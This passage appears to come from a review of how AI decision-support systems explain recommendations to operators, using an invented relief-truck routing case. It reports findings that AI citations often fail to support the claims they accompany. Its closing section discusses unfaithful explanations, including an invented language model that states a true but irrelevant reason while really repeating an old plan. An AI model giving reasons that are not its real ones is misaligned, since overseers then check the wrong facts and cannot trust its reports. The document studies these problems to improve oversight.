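Controllers did not always trust an agent they understood. They became more negative as they saw an agent repeat a mistake, and they could distrust one whose behaviour was clear and safe if it fell short of good professional practice. An operator who must decide whether to overrule a system can reasonably use an explanation in this way.

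These findings are preliminary and qualitative. Procter and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part and did not compare the display with a version that lacked the highlighting. The controllers also observed the agents instead of accepting or rejecting their proposals. The study gives good examples of what controllers can diagnose, but it does not estimate how many wrong instructions they would catch.

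### What to state for each recommendation

A reasonable minimum for an explanation is the proposed action and its goal, the fact or constraint that decided the choice, and the expected result with its margin. The deciding fact matters most because operators can check it. The convoy participants could check it against the commander's message, and the controllers could check it against the speed of the aircraft behind. It should be specific, because "route chosen for safety" gives an operator nothing to check. Experimental studies also support including the expected result, though there are fewer of them. Uncertainty is worth adding when it could change the choice between plans.

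Before adding information beyond this minimum, a designer can ask whether it could change the operator's decision and whether the operator would know which values should change it. The age of a report could change a decision, but RoboLeader's participants had no rule for when a report was too old to rely on.

Whether a piece of information is worth the time it takes to read also depends on what the operator can already see. Convoy participants who saw hazards marked on both routes gained almost nothing from reasons that listed the same hazards in words, and spent extra time reading them. An operator with a full picture of the situation probably needs help comparing the options more than another description of each.

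The relief planner's screen should still show the age of the flood report, but with an interpretation beside it. The message could read: "Take route B: 95 minutes, 25 to spare. Route A takes 60 minutes, but has a flood report from six hours ago. Reports this old are often out of date. If A is open, it is the better route." The planner then knows what the six hours imply and which fact to confirm by telephone. Wright and colleagues did not test such a message, so we can only guess whether the interpretation would restore the lost benefit.

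## Answering "why not the plan I would have chosen?"

The message about route B mentions route A because its designer guessed that planners would ask about A. Planners also think of alternatives the designer didn't foresee, such as a later departure or a road that passes a clinic. To address these, the planning system has to work out answers to planners' questions. Researchers in automated planning have developed two main methods for this. Model restriction requires the solution to include the planner's alternative, then solves the problem again. Model reconciliation looks for the facts on which the planner and the system differ.

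### What planners ask

Both methods draw on Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to each other. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) summarises Miller's view that explanations are contrastive, selective and social. They are contrastive because they compare what happened with some alternative (the "foil"), so "Why B?" usually means "Why B and not A?" They are selective because they pick out a few causes from many, and social because they take account of what the listener already knows.

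People who ask why a plan was chosen often don't say what alternative they have in mind, which can lead to a useless answer. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the question was presumably why he robbed anything.

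Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. The table groups the questions and adds examples from the relief case.

| Form of question | Relief planner's version | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | Why stop for fuel? | 75 |
| Why this action here, and not that one? | Why turn onto B and not A? | 35 |
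| Why is that action not in the plan? | Why is there no stop at the clinic? | 17 |
| Why now, or in this order? | Why leave at once and not in half an hour? | 24 |
| Other | | 17 |

The table has no separate row for questions about resources, because each action in these plans names the robot or vehicle that performs it. "Why this truck?" is therefore a question about swapping one action for another. Nobody asked why there was no plan, since every scenario came with one. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) do include that question in their list, which they drew up after interviewing future users at a manufacturing company.

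Krarup and colleagues count the first four rows, about 90% of the questions, as contrastive. The largest group involves little contrast, because its questions compare "this action" only with "not this action". Many of the people who asked them may have found a step odd without having a better plan in mind.

### Forcing the alternative into the problem

Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, describe model restriction as a wrapper around a planning system that an organisation already uses. It works as follows:

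1. The planner asks a question, such as "Why B and not C?"
2. The wrapper turns the question into a constraint: the plan must use C.
3. It adds the constraint to the original problem, and the same planning system solves the result.
4. It checks that the new plan also works in the original problem.
5. The screen shows the two plans side by side, and the planner accepts one or asks something else.

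If Π is the original problem and φ the constraint, the new problem is Π × φ. Any plan that solves it also solves Π and satisfies φ. To force an action into the plan, the software creates a marker that only this action can switch on and makes the marker an additional goal. The planning system needs no modification because it handles the marker like any other goal.

Suppose the relief planner asks about route C, a third road that takes 110 minutes. (The figures for C and for fuel are invented too.)

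| | Route B, recommended | Route C, planner's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 95 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Margin before the deadline | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Fuel | 40 litres | 46 litres |
| Chance of arriving on time | 90% | 75% |

B is better on cost, deadline and risk. A planner with no special reason to prefer C can drop it.

Suppose the planner asks why the truck can't leave in 30 minutes. It would arrive after 125 minutes by B, five minutes late, and even later by C, so the constrained problem has no solution. The planner then asks, "Why not A?" This problem has no solution either, because the system excludes any road with an open flood report.

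If the screen shows only "no plan found", these two answers look identical. The planner should treat them very differently, because simple arithmetic rules out the late departure, while the case against Route A rests on a six-hour-old report that the planner has good reason to doubt.

A better answer would name the requirements that clash. Fouilhé and colleagues compute "minimal unsolvable subsets", which are sets of goals that cannot all be met unless one is dropped, whichever one it is. They also compute "minimal correction sets", which are goals the user could give up to make the rest possible. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match clash. If the parent asks how to find time to cook, the answer is to give up the match.

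The same reasoning can cover facts and rules as well as goals. For route A, the goal "use A", the fact "A has an open flood report" and the rule "never use a road with an open flood report" together create a conflict. Removing any one of the three resolves the conflict. If the planner withdraws the report, the system recommends A.

Model restriction alone cannot produce that plan. Each question adds a constraint, and adding constraints cannot reopen a closed road, so the planner must also be able to withdraw a fact.

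Planning software may fail to find a plan because none exists or because it ran out of time. Operators should at least be able to tell whether the software has shown that no plan exists or has only failed to find one in the time allowed. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies problems that mix discrete choices with continuous quantities, for which no general method can always determine whether a plan exists. Sarwar's framework tries to prove, within set bounds, that there is no plan. It also explains an impossible task by splitting it at waypoints that any plan would have to pass. For a relief truck, such a waypoint might be the only bridge into town.

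### Alternatives that miss the point

A plan forced to include a user's suggested action can satisfy that constraint without testing the idea behind it. In Cashmore and colleagues' warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets. In the best plan, which takes 20.003 units of time, Jerry delivers both pallets even though Tom drives right up to one of them. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. With Tom forced to pick it up, the plan takes 23.504 units, but he immediately puts the pallet down again and Jerry still delivers both.

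Krarup and colleagues asked a looser version of the question, in which Tom could load the pallet at any time. In the resulting plan, Tom does deliver it, at 23.502. This is a fair test, and it supports the original plan.

They also tried requiring the forced action to contribute to a goal. When the question was why Tom did not prepare a certain shelf, this raised the plan's time from 23.004 to 29.003. In the new plan, Tom puts a pallet on that shelf and then picks it up again, which meets the requirement but is pointless. An operator should therefore check the steps in the alternative plan before trusting its time.

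The alternative is sometimes better than the recommended plan. Planning systems often stop at a good plan without finding the best one, and an added constraint can lead them to a better plan. In one of Krarup and colleagues' test problems, the constraint from a randomly generated question cut the plan's duration from about 256 to 171. An operator can therefore improve a recommendation just by questioning it, even without information the system lacks.

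### Finding the fact in dispute

Model reconciliation assumes that a recommendation puzzles people when their model of the situation differs from the system's. A model contains the facts, the goals, and the possible actions with their effects.

Let *S* be the system's model and *H* the person's model, as far as the system knows it. Let *r* be the recommended plan, which is the best one in *S*. An explanation *E* is a set of changes that brings *H* closer to *S*. Write *C*(*q*, *M*) for the cost of plan *q* in model *M*, and count the cost as infinite if the plan would not work. The "minimally complete explanation" is the smallest *E* for which

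*C*(*r*, *H* + *E*) ≤ *C*(*q*, *H* + *E*) for every plan *q*.

The explanation is the smallest set of changes to the person's model that makes the recommended plan at least as good as any other plan in the changed model.

Suppose the relief planner and the system differ on three facts:

| | System's model | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | Closed | Open |
| Roadworks on B | None | Add 10 minutes |
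| Weight of the load | 3 tonnes | 2 tonnes |

In the planner's model, A takes 60 minutes, B 105 and C 110, so B looks like a poor choice. The minimal explanation is "A is closed", because that correction alone makes B the best route, at 105 minutes against 110 for C. Listing all three differences would also work but would make the important one harder to notice. Chakraborti and colleagues also describe a type of explanation that covers only the actions in the recommended plan. Here it would include the roadworks, so the planner would learn that B is faster than expected but not why it beats A.

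All this assumes that the system's model is correct. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. In the paper's logical version, an explanation adds statements to the person's model and removes existing ones that conflict with them. For the relief planner, it would add "A is closed" and remove "A is open". If the phone call was accurate, the explanation would replace a true belief with a false one.

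The calculation is still useful because it identifies the fact that decides the choice, whoever is right about it. If "closed" is changed to "open", A becomes the best route in the system's own model too, but B remains the best route if only the roadworks or the weight is changed. The screen could therefore present the result as a disagreement to settle, so that a calculation meant to correct the planner would also reveal a possible error in the system.

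To do this, the system needs some idea of what the planner believes, but it has no record of the phone call. Vasileiou and colleagues allow for uncertainty by weighting the statements a person may believe. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) says it is unrealistic in that field to assume the human's model is known, because people would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to infer how the person's beliefs differ from the robot's, based on the person's question and the robot's own records. The question can be informative, because a planner who asks "Why not A?" probably thinks that A is open.

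### Letting the planner keep a costlier plan

*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) combines the two methods in an interactive planning tool. Its example is a fire chief responding to a fire in Tempe, Arizona. To propose an alternative, the user only needs to give a few actions and their order.

In the demonstration, the chief wants to send both small and big fire engines, post on social media and then address the press. In the system's model, sending the small engines rules out sending the big ones, and the post rules out the press address because the media will already have the news. RADAR-X looks for the smallest set of facts that makes every version of the chief's plan impossible. One conflict is enough, so RADAR-X explains only the conflict between the post and the press address.

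It can then suggest a revised plan in any of these ways:

- **Closest plan:** it keeps as many of the chief's actions as possible. In the demonstration it kept the small engines and the press address, which may not be the two the chief cared about most.
- **Conflict sets:** it shows each clashing pair and asks the chief which action to drop.
- **Plausible sets:** it lists the largest combinations that would work, and the chief picks one.

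If the chief's alternative is possible but worse by the system's measure, RADAR-X shows how much worse it is and lets the chief insist on it. Valmeekam and colleagues designed it this way because users may have preferences that aren't in the system. The relief planner, for example, may want route C because it passes a clinic that is short of supplies, which nobody has entered into the system. The comparison then shows the detour's disadvantages, including a fall in the chance of arriving on time from 90% to 75%. Accepting them may be sensible, and it would be wrong to count the override as underreliance, since B was best only for the goals entered into the system.

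### Whether the answers improve judgement

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), in which a robot had to deliver a package quickly without hitting obstacles or disturbing people in private areas. For each of these aims, the software looked for a plan that did better on it without being needlessly worse on the others, then explained why it had rejected that plan. For example, it might reject a route that was five minutes shorter because it was expected to cause 0.4 more collisions.

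The researchers gave each participant a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 for each second of travel. Participants judged whether the robot's plan was the best available under those priorities. In half the scenarios it was, and in the others the robot had planned with different priorities. All participants saw the plan and its figures, and 50 of the 99 whose answers were valid also saw the explanations.

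The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper also describes participants as 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates the effect. Its coefficients imply that, for an average participant and question, correct judgements rose from about 68% to 89% when the plan matched the participant's priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not. Participants therefore became better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, written reasons mainly increased agreement.

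It helped that participants had an exact price for everything, which few real planners do, and that the explanations showed them up to three alternative plans with figures they could add up. Seeing the alternatives may have mattered more than the reasons for rejecting them. The robot's map was always correct, so the experiment tested whether people could spot wrong priorities but not whether they could spot factual errors.

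Studies of model reconciliation have the same gap. Chakraborti and colleagues first asked 22 people to explain a robot's route to a teammate whose map was out of date. The 12 who could write as much as they liked mostly listed every difference between the maps, while the 10 who had to be brief mostly gave the minimal explanation. Some also compared the costs of other routes, which a list of corrected facts leaves out.

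In a second study, 27 people played the teammate and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and five for each explanation they requested. Most of those who asked for explanations judged correctly. But the robot's map was always the right one, and no participant had outside information, such as a phone call, that contradicted it, so anyone who believed every explanation would have done well.

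Valmeekam and colleagues gave 35 students a delivery problem and a suggested plan that looked impossible from the information they had. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their own plan, and 20 asked why it preferred its plan to all others. Those 20 had just chosen a plan of their own, so their question is further evidence that many people don't start from a specific alternative when they ask for an explanation.

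Of the students who received the two missing facts one at a time, 83% accepted the final plan, compared with 42% of those who received both at once. The groups were small and the students had chosen their own type of explanation, so this only weakly suggests that shorter answers work better. The system was also right every time, so the results don't show whether the explanations helped students understand the plan or just persuaded them to accept it.

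Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to question the warehouse plan. All could see the alternative plans, but only half saw the differences highlighted and the costs compared. Those who did were more satisfied, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3. The reported *p*-value, about one in ten million, is too small for 20 people and suggests that the test counted each answer separately. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of better decisions. Some participants wanted to know the logic behind an action as well. Comparing two plans shows how a change affects the plan's cost, but may not make the reason for an action clear.

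### Asking in ordinary language

Most of these tools make users pick a question from a menu. Language models can let users ask in their own words instead. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, language models translate the questions and answers but do no planning. One language model turns the user's question into a formal one, conventional software computes the clashes between goals, and another language model puts the result into words.

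An experiment with 131 people compared a language-model interface with one that used a menu and fixed answer templates. Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon, choosing from 19 goals with 224 minimal clashes among them. Each goal was worth points, and the best possible score was 27. The language-model group averaged 20.8 and the menu group 20.5, a difference that was not significant. The language-model group found the explanations more helpful and asked half as many questions (11.4 on average against 22.8), partly because one of their questions could cover several goals.

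Letting people word their own questions may matter less than helping them decide what to ask. In a pilot, people struggled to think of questions, so the researchers added suggestions, and participants took 62% of their questions from these.

Of the 100 questions the researchers checked, the system interpreted 91 correctly. In some of the other nine, it answered from the earlier conversation when it should have run a new calculation. The researchers used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. They did not measure whether the final wording matched the computed result. This matters more to an operator, because a fluent answer could leave out the clash that determined the plan.

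### Waiting times and wrong models

Solving a problem again takes time. In Krarup and colleagues' tests of 840 constrained problems, the typical extra wait was under four seconds, but 86 problems had no answer within the time limit, which was three minutes for most. Questions that removed an action failed most often, in 30 of 120 cases. Even after 12 questions in a row, with every constraint kept, 20 of 30 problems had solutions within five minutes. RADAR-X needed 51 seconds to explain the clash in the fire chief's plan. That is acceptable for a mission planner but too slow for a dispatcher with 30 seconds, unless the system has worked out answers to the most likely questions in advance.

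Errors in the planning model are harder to deal with. Cashmore and colleagues check every alternative against the original model because users already trust it. This catches plans that the model doesn't allow, but it can't catch a mistake in the model itself. If roadworks mean that B really takes 130 minutes, B will still appear 15 minutes faster than C in the comparison, and the truck will arrive ten minutes late. Krarup and colleagues accept that a user may end up rejecting every plan offered, possibly because the system's model is deficient. A planner can tell that the model is deficient only by finding out where the 95-minute figure came from.

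## Showing the evidence used, in a form the operator can check

A travel time of 95 minutes for route B might come from a map distance, an assumed truck speed and a list of roadworks last updated on Friday. A planner who sees only "95 minutes" can't tell which of these to doubt. Showing the evidence lets the planner confirm or correct each input.

Depending on the system, the evidence can include:

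- the input values, such as "flood report on route A: open"
- the source and age of each value
- how much each value affected the result
- similar past cases and how they turned out
- for systems built on language models, the documents the software retrieved and the passages it cites

An operator can often check a value or its source with a telephone call, but can't use one to check how much the value affected the result, because that is a fact about the software. Most experiments have nevertheless tested displays that show this effect.

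### How an attribution score works

Feature attribution scores each input by how much it moved the system's output. One common method uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a jointly earned reward among players. SHAP, a popular software tool, estimates these values.

Suppose the relief system replaced its fixed rule about flood reports with a trained model that estimates the chance that a road is flooded. The model has two inputs, and these are its estimates for route A (all invented):

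| Inputs available to the model | Estimated chance of flooding |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Open flood report | 45% |
| High river | 15% |
| Open flood report and high river | 75% |

The effect of each input depends on which one the model receives first. If the report comes first, it adds 40 percentage points and the river then adds 30. If the river comes first, it adds 10 and the report then adds 60. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, so the report's value is (40 + 60)/2 = 50 and the river's is (30 + 10)/2 = 20. The two values add up to the whole rise from 5% to 75%.

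For *n* inputs, the score of input *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's estimate from the inputs in *S* alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Three inputs have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so software usually approximates the sum.

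The planner's screen might show "flood report +50, river level +20". Each score measures only that item's effect on the estimate, so the flood report would score 50 whether it was true or false. The planner could therefore mistake a false report for strong evidence of a flood.

The planner also can't tell from the score whether the model weights the report sensibly. Suppose route A reopened within six hours in 14 of its last 20 floods. A six-hour-old report should then count for much less than a new one, but a model that ignores age would give both 50 points.

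Nor does the score answer the planner's most likely question, which is what happens if the report is wrong. Without the report, the estimate falls by 60 points, not 50, to 15%. A message reading "75% likely to be flooded, or 15% if you disregard the six-hour-old report" would be more useful than the two scores. (Whether a score matches what the model really did is a separate problem.)

### What happened when people saw the weights

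For some simple models, a system can show the exact weights instead of estimated scores. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this helps people catch errors. The study is now old and used linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But its findings are about people's attention, so better models would not necessarily change them.

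Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the model's help. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

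Participants who saw the weights of a model with only two inputs were the best at predicting its output, but they were worse than the other participants at correcting its largest error.

The researchers had chosen the apartment because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. A developer with time to audit a model can use weights this way, but participants working through one apartment after another mostly did not.

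The numbers probably distracted them from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before seeing the model, and the weights did no measurable harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights again did harm among participants who did not see it, but made no significant difference among those who did. A relief planner would probably gain more from a warning about an odd input than from a table of weights.

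Seeing what influenced a system can also prompt people to overrule it without making them better at choosing when to do so. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, but one highlighted gendered words such as "she" and the other highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research". People who saw either set of highlights were not significantly more accurate than people who saw none.

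*When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the system when it highlighted gendered words. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. The participants had good reason to distrust a system that relied on "she", but the highlighted word didn't help them decide whether a particular woman was a professor. They classified more women as professors, whether or not the women were professors. This made the error rates for men and women more equal, but only by changing which errors people made. When the highlighted words were relevant to the job, the error rates became less equal.

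Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) claim better results for fairness in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The average gap between participants' accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points unaided to 17 with advice and 11 with the chart added.

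But each participant made only eight decisions unaided, compared with 16 with advice and 32 with the chart, and gaps based on few decisions tend to be larger by chance. A person with no bias who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 decisions respectively. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not matter, but chance could still explain nearly all of this improvement. The charts were also randomly generated, so they could not have helped anyone identify a wrong recommendation.

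### Making a check cheaper than the task

Fok and Weld explain results like these by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three it happened without the explanation too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had appeared.

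One of their examples is a system that answers "Ulm" when someone asks where Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer in seconds. Highlighting the words of praise in a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld also use the example of a maze. A path drawn through it proves that a particular exit is reachable, but they expect people to need the shortest path to each of three exits to judge which is nearest. Similarly, a planner needs the evidence on routes A and C as well as B to judge whether B is the best route.

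A check must also be worth the effort. Suppose a recommendation is wrong with probability *q* and an uncaught error costs *L*. Working out the answer from scratch costs *R*, and checking the recommendation costs *K*. If checks catch every error and the operator then finds the right answer, the expected costs are:

- accept without checking: *qL*
- check, and start again only if the recommendation is wrong: *K* + *qR*
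- ignore the recommendation and start from scratch: *R*

Checking is the best choice only if the time it takes, *K*, is less than both (1 − *q*)*R* and *q*(*L* − *R*). Suppose the relief system is wrong 20% of the time (*q*), accepting a wrong recommendation loses 35 minutes (*L*) and planning from scratch takes ten (*R*). If the planner can check with a two-minute telephone call, the expected loss is four minutes, compared with seven for accepting the recommendation unchecked and ten for starting again. If the call took six minutes, the expected loss would be eight, and the planner would do better to accept the recommendation unchecked. Some overreliance may therefore be a reasonable response to evidence that takes too long to check.

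*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people that tested this trade-off. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

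The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in 10-by-10 and 25-by-25 mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, which took far more effort to solve, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. When participants received the same path as a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which was harder to follow, they relied on wrong answers about as much as people with no explanation.

Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, as expected from the calculation above. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to follow.

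In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, and the method has limited practical use because a system that can detect an illegal step shouldn't recommend a path that contains one.

Anyone who followed the path could see the error, even in the ordinary version. By contrast, an out-of-date flood report looks the same on the screen as an accurate one, so the relief planner must check it against something outside the system. The display can make this check easier by showing whom to call and what to ask.

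### Similar past cases

Experiments disagree about whether similar cases help. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people made better decisions with examples than with attribution scores, and did better together with the AI than either did alone. The scores also increased overreliance. But *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared examples, scores and a combination of the two among 274 people, and found that none improved reliance over advice without an explanation. People shown examples also relied more on wrong advice.

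The participants in the 2023 study had to think aloud, and Casolin and colleagues say this may have made them study the examples more carefully. An operator with other work to do may glance at a similar case and take it as confirmation. A count of outcomes, such as "reopened within six hours in 14 of the last 20 floods", is probably safer than one hand-picked flood, because the planner can see how often the road stayed closed longer.

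### Sources and citations

Language models can supply documents as evidence, which seems closer to the Einstein example than to a table of weights. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this kind of evidence with 308 people, who received advice while answering difficult yes-or-no style factual questions. The researchers had generated the advice with AI tools in mid-2024, and it was right half the time. It came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

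| Shown with the advice | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of accuracy on right and wrong advice. People agreed so often with wrong advice partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

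Explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong advice, whereas sources increased agreement with right advice and reduced it with wrong advice. People gave the most correct answers here when shown sources alone, but that result depends on how often the advice is right. If the rates at which people accepted right advice and wrong advice stayed the same, showing both explanations and sources would produce more correct answers once the advice was right more than about 57% of the time, although people shown sources alone would still catch more errors.

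Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When the advice was wrong, participants answered correctly only 37.0% of the time if they clicked, compared with 24.2% if they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly be because more careful people were more likely to click.

Contradictions in the explanation were easier to notice. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half in Brazil. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so the questions may account for some of the difference. Still, software that flagged such conflicts would give operators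 a check that takes only seconds.

The sources in the experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but citations from AI systems often fall short of that standard. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports from 14 language models. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to pages on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. An operator who opens a link and sees a relevant page could easily assume it supports the claim.

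As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the sources stayed on topic. A long list of sources therefore doesn't show that the claims are reliable.

These figures may be somewhat too harsh, because an AI judge checked the claims and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The method also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks with different results. In the first, from 2025, support ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the second, from 2026, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in their questions and scoring, so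 they don't show whether citations are improving. An organisation would need to measure citation accuracy on its own documents.

A system can make a claim easier to check by showing the exact source passage beside it instead of a link to the whole document. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. The operator no longer has to search for the passage but must still judge whether it supports the claim.

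### An evidence panel for the relief planner

The relief planner's panel should start with the fact that ruled out route A, because the recommendation depends on it. The details below are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Evidence | What the planner sees | How the planner can check or use it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact | Route A ruled out: open flood report | Withdraw the report and run the plan again |
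| Source and age | District road office, 06:10, six hours ago. No newer report in the system. | Call the office on the number shown |
| Original wording | "Water over the road at the south bridge" | Ask whether the south bridge is open |
| Past cases | Road reopened within six hours in 14 of the last 20 floods | Open the list of floods and reopening times |
| Effect on the plan | If A is open, take A: 60 minutes. If not, take B: 95 minutes. | Decide whether a call is worth the time |
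| Travel times | Distance, assumed speed and roadworks for A, B and C | Correct any value that is wrong |
| Unusual inputs | Roadworks list for B last updated on Friday | Confirm B before the truck leaves |

The planner can use the past cases to interpret the age of the report, which RoboLeader's participants had no way to do. The original wording matters because the caller may have meant a different road. The planner can ask about the south bridge by name.

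The panel should immediately show the first five rows and any warning about an unusual input. The travel-time details and any attribution scores can stay hidden until the planner asks for them. If a language model writes the panel, the software should copy the report's wording directly from the record and mark any claim without a supporting passage.

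## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

The evidence panel shows the flood report as the reason the system ruled out route A. That is correct if the system follows a fixed rule about flood reports. With other kinds of software, the reason on the screen may not be what produced the recommendation, so a planner who checks it may be checking the wrong thing.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

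Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which people often confuse. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the system reached its output.

Suppose a language model now recommends the relief routes. Its prompt contains today's road data and last week's plan, which used route B. Today A has an open flood report, B takes 130 minutes because of new roadworks, and C takes 110. The model recommends B and gives the reason "Route A has an open flood report". The planner calls the road office, learns that A is under water, and sends the truck down B, where it arrives ten minutes late. The model had repeated last week's plan. The stated reason was true and the planner checked it properly, but that reason had nothing to do with the choice of B over C.

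Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to how the model reached its output, because anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which users who saw one kind of explanation at a time trusted answers as much with unfaithful explanations as with faithful ones.

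### Where the reasons come from

The risk that a stated reason isn't the real one depends on how the software produces it. A rule-based system can print the rule it applied. A planning system with explicit constraints can remove one constraint, solve the problem again and show whether the plan changes. In both cases the reason comes from the same computation as the recommendation.

A designer can still break that link, for example by writing the on-screen message separately from the rule and later updating only the rule. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing. Researchers once treated attention weights, which show how strongly a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation of its output, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

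A learned model, such as a neural network trained on past floods, has no list of rules to show the operator. A separate method, such as attribution scoring, has to estimate the reasons afterwards. The estimate is simpler than the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Some systems instead use a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns what a person would say about such a case, which may not be why the model made its recommendation.

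Language models can write their own rationales. Reasoning models also write a "chain of thought" before answering, a series of steps that looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that these steps can form a valid path to the answer without being the computation that produced it. People can't read that computation directly, so researchers use indirect tests of whether the text is faithful to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

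### Changing the input

The most direct test is to change the input that supposedly mattered:

1. Find the input that the explanation gives as the reason.
2. Remove it, or change it to another realistic value, and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the system again, several times if its answers vary.
4. See whether the output changes.

In the relief case, the tester changes A's status from closed to open. If the flood report was the real reason for recommending B, the system should now recommend A, which takes 60 minutes. If it still recommends B, something else is responsible. Deleting last week's plan from the prompt would change the recommendation to C, showing that the plan was the cause.

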